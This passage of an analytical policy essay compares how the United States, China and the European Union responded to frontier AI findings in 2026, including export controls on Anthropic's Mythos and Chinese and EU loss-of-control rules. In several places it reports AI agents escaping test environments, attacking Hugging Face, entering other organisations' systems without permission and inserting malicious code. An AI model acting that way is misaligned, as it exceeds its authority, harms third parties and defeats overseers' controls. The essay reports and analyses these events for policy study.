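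The officials' best reply is that the particular bypass mattered less than someone finding one in three days, and that the next might expose more. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This repeats the earlier argument that a lead gives the country time to make repairs.

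A nationality rule is a strange remedy for a bypass, since an American criminal could use the bypass too. Officials may have chosen it partly because of the law available. They first asked Anthropic to hold back the models altogether, and turned to export controls, which they could impose in a day, only after it refused. Their next decisions are better evidence of their preferences. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved.

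Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after what he called an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research.

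| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's most capable models |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations, and the NSA |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Mythos 5 only) |
| 1 July | The public (Fable 5) and approved American organisations (Mythos 5), with talks continuing on foreign partners |

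Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing of AI models, his Commerce Department required a licence for two of them. This was legally consistent because the June order left existing export law unchanged. The administration objected to licensing that would slow Americans down but accepted it as a way to keep foreigners out. However, the export restrictions stopped Americans too, because the product was sold worldwide over the internet. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment, since companies still could not tell what officials would require of the next model.

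### The Pentagon and the NSA

The government was also divided over whether to use Anthropic's models itself. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March, after contract talks broke down, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Federal agencies were told to stop using its technology, and defence contractors had to certify that they did not use it in military work. Yet the NSA was reportedly using Mythos. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, calls this "a telling contradiction".

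The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its reported use of Anthropic's model conflicts with the department's own label for the company. Rostoum argues that Washington had previously kept that label for companies that a foreign adversary might exploit, such as Huawei and Kaspersky, and that applying it to Anthropic was closer to a negotiating tactic than a security judgment. The NSA's reported use of the model supports this, because the agency would be very unlikely to run software that officials really thought might be compromised.

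Both decisions assume that the state needs the best model and must not depend on a company's permission to use it. The Pentagon tried to force the company to accept that, while the NSA used what it could get. In the June memorandum, Trump largely adopted the Pentagon's position as a rule for all suppliers, but with exceptions for "mission-critical applications", which would probably cover the NSA. In September, ABC News still described the Pentagon as *trying* to apply the label, so it may not have been firmly in place.

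### Trump's statements in the autumn

From September to November, Trump's language changed far more than his argument. In Ireland on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he said "we can put guardrails" on AI but complained that unnamed "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day, in a series of posts, he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he also told an audience of technology executives by phone that "the robots will not be taking over".

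On 14 September Trump also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, presumably a reference to the June controls. So even that day he denied only the risk of losing control of AI, not the danger of a powerful model in the wrong hands.

Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. On 24 September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), even as officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on the subject. Two days later he ruled out "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot", as Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the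 Washington Examiner. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he still saw AI mainly as a security matter.

Trump then softened his tone. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

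New evidence does not explain the change well. The July intrusion into Hugging Face and Amodei's warning both came before the "hoax" posts, and the British results on OpenAI's Astra models came out only in December. Trump may have received classified briefings in between, but he did not mention any.

The timing fits a political explanation better. RTL Today reports that data centres had become a major issue in the November midterm elections, and Trump gave the CBS interview after Republicans lost seats. He also said in the interview that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, which the losses gave him more reason to do.

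Even so, little seems to have changed except the tone. Trump had already accepted guardrails in principle on 13 September, with the same condition about China. The one statement that would go further is in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), a brief report published hours after the Shenzhen speech. If the report is accurate, this was a real shift from September, when he said he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI, though it is unclear what rules he had in mind.

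### Is this strategic culture or ordinary politics?

A sceptic could explain most of this record without mentioning culture. Sacks apparently helped to stop the May draft and, according to Axios, secured the ban on licensing in the June order. Business Standard reports that Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had an outsized influence on the White House's approach to China and AI, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Basu lists other reasons the AI boom appeals to Trump, including a rising stock market and technology leaders competing for his attention. Trump also uses the word "hoax" for climate change and the Russia investigation. And the policy had changed with the president, since Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's order on AI oversight.

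As this objection says, lobbying explains a good deal, particularly the hostility to regulation, but it explains less than it seems to. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all wanted a slower pace, while Huang thought people were exaggerating the risks. An observer could therefore have credited lobbyists whichever side Trump had taken. Johnston found the same fault in loose cultural explanations, which can also fit opposite outcomes.

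The administration also acted against important companies when it thought foreigners might gain. The June letter hurt Anthropic, then worth more than $900 billion, although its feud with the Pentagon may have made it an easy target. OpenAI had no such feud but still had to limit GPT-5.6. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese access to American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule hardly helps Nvidia, though officials issued it when critics of China in Congress were pressing for tighter controls.

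Some evidence suggests that concern about losing the technological lead extends beyond one party or one set of donors. Amodei, whom Trump accused of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", also worries about China's advantages in AI. Rostoum, who criticises the administration's treatment of Anthropic, calls keeping pace with China "an urgent strategic priority". Both disagree with Trump about regulation but share his view of what the country stands to lose. By the standard set out earlier, concern about the lead is a much better candidate for a cultural belief than dislike of regulation.

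But a shared concern need not come from culture. Officials of almost any country with America's share of the world's AI computing power would want to keep it. Trump explained his refusal to work with China on AI by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." By that reasoning, he should become more willing to cooperate if the lead disappears. Such a shift would suggest that the concern comes from national interest, because a cultural belief should change more slowly.

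## China: development and security under state control

Chinese officials judge AI findings by the official formula that the country must coordinate development and security. They want AI in every part of the economy, and they want the state to be able to control it. They have discussed the risk of losing control of AI in official documents since 2024, two years before Trump dismissed the idea as a hoax. But they still support releasing powerful open-weight models, which nobody can recall after people download them.

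The weight of a Chinese statement on AI risk depends on who makes it. Xi Jinping and the Communist Party's journals set the general direction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI, the Ministry of State Security hunts spies and protects Party rule, and the Foreign Ministry responds to other governments. Engineers and academics write much of the technical guidance but cannot commit the state to anything.

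### The case for pursuing development and security together

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, gives the formula a legal basis. A single clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that lawmakers did not treat AI as a danger to be contained, but did not exempt it from oversight either. Zou writes that a focus only on development would leave face-swapping and voice cloning unrestrained, while a focus only on security would hold back useful products such as office assistants. In July Xi compared AI to a horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day and should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua explained that keeping AI controllable does not mean shackling it.

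All this assumes that AI is very powerful but that a capable state can govern it. Aqib Zakaria, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks Chinese officials see AI much as they see the internet, as something to spread as widely as possible with good cybersecurity. He sums up their position in the newsletter's *Kimi and Xi* as "Why can't you do both?" Officials have some reason for this confidence. The Party put hundreds of millions of people online while keeping control over what they could read, though many foreigners had expected the internet to weaken its rule.

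Officials also think it would be dangerous to fall behind. In an essay whose opening David Cowhig (2026) translated, State Security Minister Chen Yixin calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and describes innovation as "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement". This attitude is older than AI policy. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places China's approach to AI in a long history of treating science as an engine of development and state-building. He describes a mural installed in a new Beijing subway station in 1984, at the start of Deng Xiaoping's reforms, that celebrates papermaking, printing, the compass and gunpowder. This history is closer to the kind of evidence Johnston wanted, because it comes from outside the decisions it might explain. Still, American export controls on chips would make almost any government worry about falling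 behind, whatever its history.

Officials see disorder at home as the nearest threat. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, according to Chen. A fake video could already start a riot or a bank run, while an AI takeover is still hypothetical. Someone who thinks the Party's control keeps a country of 1.4 billion people stable would reasonably deal with the threat of disorder first.

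The weakest part of this case is the assumption that the state can govern AI, because officials can only control what they can detect. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admitted in September that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The comparison with the internet may also mislead officials, because an AI system, unlike a web page, might find ways around their controls.

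### How loss of control entered official documents

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to become more controllable. In September 2024, a national standards committee guided by the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which contained the first explicit scenario for loss of control. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework does not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

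Version 2.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to human survival and to the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

Under the proposed safeguards described in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also covered the possibility that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

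Sheehan and Singer think the committee wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese readers. It released the document at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. If that is right, the drafters probably meant what they wrote about loss of control, since they had little reason to include it for show. But the framework is not binding, and it lists loss of control as one of nearly thirty risks. China's binding AI rules have so far come mainly from concern about politically sensitive content. In late 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

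In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software flaws. The term seems to mean failures such as an agent deleting a company's files and ignoring an order to stop. These are more ordinary than the danger in the 2024 framework, and a regulator can write practical rules for them.

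In his first appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on 17 July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xinhua also quotes him as saying that measures to prevent loss of control needed timely improvement. In the same speech, he urged countries to oppose the overuse of national security as a justification in AI, an obvious reference to American export controls.

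Irene Zhang, also of ChinaTalk, doubts that Xi gives the CAC specific instructions in speeches like this one. She thinks he was reinforcing the ideology and signalling the general direction. Regulators seem to have followed that signal. On 14 September the standards committee published version 3.0 of the framework, which is still guidance and not law. The committee adopted the wording of Xi's second point, on risk awareness and safe, controllable AI, as a guiding principle, as shown in the regulator's own notice (网信中国, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new version concentrates on autonomous agents and robots and names loss of control as a core risk.

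In two years, loss of control over AI had gone from a remote scenario in a technical document to a subject for China's leader. Most of that shift came before the public knew about the July intrusion into Hugging Face, so the events of 2026 cannot have started it. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. That gives Party leaders a reason to take the danger seriously even if they care little about Western arguments.

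### From analysts' respect for Mythos to officials' fear of it

The first Chinese reactions to Mythos that reached foreign readers came mostly from analysts and journalists. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects several from April. Few of these writers loudly doubted Anthropic's account of what the model could do, which is surprising because Claude is sometimes nicknamed "anti-China AI" in China. One security researcher said that if the account was true, half the people working in internet security should jump into a river, but later called this hyperbole. A writer for the business outlet Founder Park was more cynical and imagined Anthropic collecting protection money from companies that wanted their flaws found first.

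China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC expected the country's critical infrastructure to stay exposed to software flaws for longer because Chinese companies lacked access to Mythos. This was probably the argument that mattered most to the government. Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals rely heavily on open-source software and common operating systems in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme, could use the model to find and repair these flaws, while Chinese companies had to search without it. IDC's argument is slightly overstated, because anyone can install a repair to open-source software once its maintainers publish it. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Chinese companies would only start work then.

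By August, Chinese officials reportedly saw Mythos as a possible weapon against their country. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the officials also resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use the model even for ordinary purposes. They were drafting responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Sanctions would have had little effect on Anthropic because it does not operate in China.

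The respectful Chinese comments in April came from analysts and the fearful ones in August from officials, who may have been afraid all along, so the comments don't establish that Chinese opinion changed. American policy had also changed in between. With its June export order, Washington signaled that it considered the model too dangerous for foreigners to have, which would worry any government denied access.

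The Hugging Face intrusion raised a different issue, because nobody had ordered OpenAI's agents to attack the company. In a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, Zhong Yan compared the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with those who consider the risk real, and wrote that the right response was to speed up governance and on no account to give up developing AI.

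Zhong blamed the incident partly on the United States, for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety. A month later, in August, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a testing environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. American policy can hardly be responsible for that, so Zhong's explanation looks incomplete. A simpler explanation is that capable agents in both countries sometimes get around restrictions.

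### Four Chinese responses in September 2026

In early September three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and on 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. Several parts of the Chinese system responded.

| Who responded | Role | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin, 13 September | Minister of State Security | Political and social stability, followed by hacking |
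| Guo Jiakun, 14 September | Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition |
| National standards committee, 14 September | Technical body under the CAC | Loss of control, especially of agents and robots |
| Global Times, September | Party-run newspaper | Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic |

Chen's essay, in the CAC's magazine, is the most detailed of the four and lists six risks. The first is that hostile forces will use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) translates him as calling this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". The second is hacking, and he names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that attack and defence are becoming fully automated. The other four are espionage and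 data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, damage to the way the state manages society, and AI in warfare. Martin notes that Chen does not accuse anyone of using either American model against China and does not discuss China's own hacking.

The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. The columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, takes this as a glimpse of the country's biggest fears, but it may reflect Chen's job more than China's views. His ministry runs the secret police and foreign intelligence, so he would probably put political subversion first whatever he thought of more distant dangers. The day after his essay appeared, the standards committee, which is responsible for technical risk, named loss of control as a core risk.

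Chen's proposals closely fit the official formula. He wanted a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, faster legislation, and more research into Chinese chips and software. He saw dependence on foreign technology as a security risk in itself, so by his reasoning a country can become safer by developing AI faster. An American reader might consider the research into chips and software industrial policy.

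The Foreign Ministry and the Global Times both rejected a slowdown without denying the danger. According to a headline in The Straits Times, the Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a Cold War tactic. Yet on 10 September the Global Times had carried a news report, also translated by Cowhig, on the Anthropic researchers' warnings. The newspaper was apparently willing to tell its readers about the danger but objected to an American company's plan for addressing it. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes the same combination in the government as a whole.

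The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and has called its ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. If everyone slowed down while the chip controls remained, China would stay in second place. But the Chinese objection depends on the terms of the slowdown. A slowdown by American companies alone would have helped China catch up, so the Cold War charge makes sense only if the newspaper expected Washington or Anthropic to demand that Chinese companies slow down too, or to tighten the chip controls further.

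### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

On 16 November *Qiushi* published an essay on the global governance of AI, signed Qing Yuan. It describes deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and the danger that military algorithms could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing finds it more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI abilities grow extremely fast, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

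Observers disagree about how much this matters. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the key phrase more loosely, to mean an "intelligence burst".

The idea was not new in China. The expert commentary on the CAC's website had already mentioned human survival. In January the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A month later an expert told China Daily that such a system would be harder to control and might be "super-malevolent". But these experts were giving their own views. *Qiushi* explains the Party's thinking to its members, so its editors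 would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival that the leadership considered foolish. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November, which suggests that the editors still stood by it.

The essay also describes the risk as more immediate than the earlier documents do. The 2024 framework could not rule out the behavior in future AI, while Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of it. Qing does not identify the evidence, but the Hugging Face intrusion and the British test of Kimi K3 both came between the two documents. If they influenced Qing, the findings of 2026 changed how at least some people close to the Party leadership see the risk.

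The recommendations changed much less. An extract on the journal's website repeats that countries should coordinate development and security, keep AI under human control and respect each other's choice of regulation. They should begin by cooperating on subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rival blocs cannot yet agree on anything more sensitive. Qing hopes small projects will build trust. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it would do almost nothing in the near term about an intelligence explosion, and Qing does not ask anyone to slow down.

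The essay appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but it probably had no diplomatic purpose, since it ran in a Chinese-language journal for Party members. More likely, loss of control had become an acceptable subject at the top of the Party, but the leadership had not decided to do much more about it. A new binding rule would be better evidence of a policy shift. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, but that falls far short of requiring developers to prove that their models will stay under control.

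### Kimi K3 and the support for open-weight models

Open-weight models bring China's goals of development and security into conflict. They spread Chinese AI quickly and cheaply, but once a developer releases a model's weights, the state can no longer control how people around the world use it.

Some officials had doubts about open models before Kimi K3 appeared. The 2025 framework warned that flaws in an open model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones. It proposed more assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that regulators were considering restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

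Moonshot announced Kimi K3 later that month anyway, and then released its weights. ChinaTalk saw no sign that officials had examined the model closely beforehand. China requires a security review before a company offers an AI service to the public, but Zakaria does not think the reviewers check a model's skill at hacking or biology. In the same week, Xi spoke in favour of open source in Shanghai, and Xinhua presented openness and human control as parts of one programme.

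This support did not visibly change after K3 escaped from the British testing environment in August. On 13 August, the Global Times feature *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) presented the release of K3 as a national achievement. On 23 September, the commentator Zhou Li praised K3 and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, because anyone could download them. In November, Qing listed open-source sharing among the areas of cooperation that geopolitical rivalry was holding back.

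Zhou's article also reports, as a success for China, that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. This is inconsistent with Chen Yixin's description, ten days earlier, of the same kind of ability in American models as a serious risk to China's infrastructure. Officials could answer that defenders benefit from a model they can inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face, for example, analysed the July intrusion with GLM-5.2 after more restricted American models had proved less useful. But criminals, including those who want to attack Chinese targets, can download GLM-5.3 too.

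There are sensible reasons why K3's test result might not have changed the policy. Getting around a testing environment is a fault in a model's behaviour, and OpenAI's closed models had done something similar, so keeping K3's weights secret would not have prevented it. Secrecy might have made the fault easier to fix, though, since nobody can update every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk judged in July that K3 was still less capable at hacking than Mythos. K3 is also very large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Zakaria thinks running it takes about a dozen specialised chips and perhaps a couple of million dollars. A petty criminal could not easily afford that, although an organised gang could.

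China also has a lot to lose by closing its models. Xinhua reports that users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, have used Chinese models more than American ones since February, and that firms such as Siemens and Airbnb have turned to Chinese AI. Analysts cited by Martin see open-weight models partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards abroad. Even Chen Yixin, whose ministry has most reason to fear the spread of hacking tools, criticised "closed-source ecosystems" in his essay, though he also warned that an open-source agent tool nicknamed "Lobster" could let outsiders take control of a user's device.

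Officials may have changed more than they have said in public. Zhang thinks the CAC is in close contact with the leading AI companies and probably knows what their models can do before release, whatever the written rules require. If so, officials could stop a release with a phone call. Schneider expects them to become much less permissive once a Chinese model matches Mythos, because the benefits of openness are spread thinly while the harm would fall on a security state that does not want to share hacking tools. In July he put the chance that Beijing would allow such a model's release with little intervention at 20%, while two of his colleagues put it at 35% and 45%.

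They may find out soon. In June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, which develops GLM, said China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year.

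## The European Union: rights, common rules and technological sovereignty

In the European Union, a test result about an AI model can create legal duties for the company that built it. EU officials have to act through the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI sold or used in the 27 member states, whereas Chinese regulators may be able to stop a release with a phone call. In August 2026, EU officials gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on frontier models. The same summer, they postponed the rules that protect people such as job applicants. In November, the EU's national leaders mostly discussed computing power and investment.

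The European Commission, led by Ursula von der Leyen, proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. National leaders set the EU's general direction in the European Council, chaired by António Costa. Member states keep their own security agencies, so a finding about AI and hacking concerns both the EU and national governments.

### Rights, precaution and a common market

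EU officials start with AI's effects on the individual. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program usually cannot see how it works, and she does not benefit from the money it saves employers. Officials think she has a right to protection even if this slows innovation. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for democracy and justice, applied this idea to geopolitics in May when he said that "our digital sovereignty ultimately rests on our democratic sovereignty", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *'When data moves, privacy rights travel with it'* (2026). By this reasoning, Europeans who accept AI on whatever terms its makers offer give up some of their ability to govern themselves.

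Officials also defend acting before the evidence is complete, because a false alarm about a model causes some delay, while a missed warning could mean a hacked power grid. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel similarly warned in July that clear evidence may come too late to act on. Farrell points out that EU law seldom lets companies decide whether medicines, aircraft or chemicals are safe enough to sell. This practice predates frontier AI and comes from other fields, so it is the kind of evidence Johnston asked for.

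The argument for common rules is more practical. A company that obeys one law can sell to 450 million people, while 27 national laws would cost more to follow and would tempt governments to weaken their own to attract companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, adds that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, as Risto Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

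These arguments support having rules more clearly than they support making them strict. A single market needs common rules, but those rules could be lax. Precaution can also be a reason to move quickly, if officials think that falling behind in AI would do irreversible damage.

### How a finding becomes a duty

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. The rules cover models with "high-impact capabilities". CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that regulators judge these capabilities mainly by the computing power used in training, but that the Commission can also designate a model because of what it can do. An alarming test result could therefore bring a model under the rules.

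The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. It names four dangers that every signatory must assess:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

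Suppose Anthropic, which signed the Code, wanted to sell Claude Mythos Preview in the EU. The British result, in which the model finished a simulated 32-step attack, would count as evidence of cyber offence. The model's escape from a test environment would be relevant to loss of control. Anthropic would have to finish its assessment and safeguards two weeks before release, and could release the model only if the remaining risk was acceptable and likely to stay so.

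Anthropic would make that judgment itself, although the AI Office could challenge it. The Act requires no official approval before a company releases a model with systemic risk. Farrell contrasts this with AI systems for hiring or law enforcement, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. He would like the EU to require authorisation for the most capable models too.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, including for refusing access to a model. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. California's law on frontier models, which covers similar dangers, caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Commission can also threaten a ban, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

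| Rules in the AI Act | Position in late 2026 | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 | National authorities |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026 | Mainly national authorities |
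| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | Deferred from August 2026 to December 2027 | Mainly national authorities |

### Mythos as evidence of dependence

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, EU officials had no known access to the model and no power yet to demand it. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment on whether it was in contact with the company, and the Commission did not answer when asked whether the AI Office's regular dialogue with Anthropic under the Code covered Mythos, so officials may have known more than they could say.

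Part of the difficulty was legal. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, thought the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market, which would have triggered binding obligations. The AI Office was also short of people. After the announcement, Virkkunen disclosed that 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. Farrell adds that the Commission renewed the contracts of the office's technology specialists each year, for six years at most.

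European officials took the hacking results seriously as a danger. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen stressed how cheap attacks could become. A major software flaw can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, while a model may be able to produce a working attack in minutes or hours for little more than the price of computing power.

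Defenders also needed Mythos, and Anthropic decided who got it, so the finding about hacking raised concerns about Europe's position. Claudia Plattner, the head of the BSI, thought that whether such tools would reach the open market had serious implications for European sovereignty. Bengio worried that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks. At this stage the complaint was about private power, a concern Americans could share.

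The US export order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from everyone, changed the European complaint. Within two days, the Commission said that such controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). American officials worried about what foreigners might do with the models, while the Commission objected that Europeans could not use them. After June, a European official could reasonably conclude that another government might cut off a tool that European banks and hospitals needed to defend themselves.

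The Commission continued to cooperate with Washington, and two weeks later the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also joined individually. Officials probably thought membership would make Europe less likely to be cut off again, at least until it had more capacity of its own.

In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Europe therefore solved its immediate problem by negotiating, without building new data centres, which weakens the argument that Mythos proved the need for European computing power. Britain had likewise secured its early test by building an expert institute. But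 expertise would not have protected anyone from the June order, and officials who expect another such order have a better reason to want European models.

### The Commission's response to the September warnings

Von der Leyen responded to the September warnings in her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September, four days after Amodei called for a slowdown and two days after Trump's "hoax" posts. She warned that AI could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale and that models able to improve themselves were a growing danger. She cited agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. Referring to AI companies' chief executives, she said, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*).

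Von der Leyen took the executives' warning seriously, while Trump and the Global Times had dismissed it. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" almost word for word.

The speech was much less specific about what the EU would do. Von der Leyen offered to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). She also wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and verifying what developers do. Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found no clear red lines. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

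The EU has little to lose by supporting a slowdown, because it has few frontier developers and a pause by American companies might help European ones catch up. Her support for slowing down is therefore weak evidence that EU officials think a catastrophe more likely than others do. Her description of the danger is better evidence. Virkkunen took a similar position and promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite Trump's opposition. The EU also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

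In October the Commission used its new powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the July intrusion into Hugging Face and a second case, in which an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office wanted more. It asked about the security of test environments, evaluation by outsiders and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

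Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, however, and the dispute may depend on what counts as such a test. OpenAI meant to run its test in a closed environment, but its agents attacked a real company. The exemption probably applies if intention is what matters, while the AI Office has a stronger case if the result is. The Act might also apply because EU guidelines treat even internal use of a model as placing it on the market when that use is essential to a service offered in the EU.

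A win for the companies would leave a large gap, because loss of control is one of the four dangers listed in the Code, and the clearest real example of it in 2026 happened during testing.

### The Digital Omnibus

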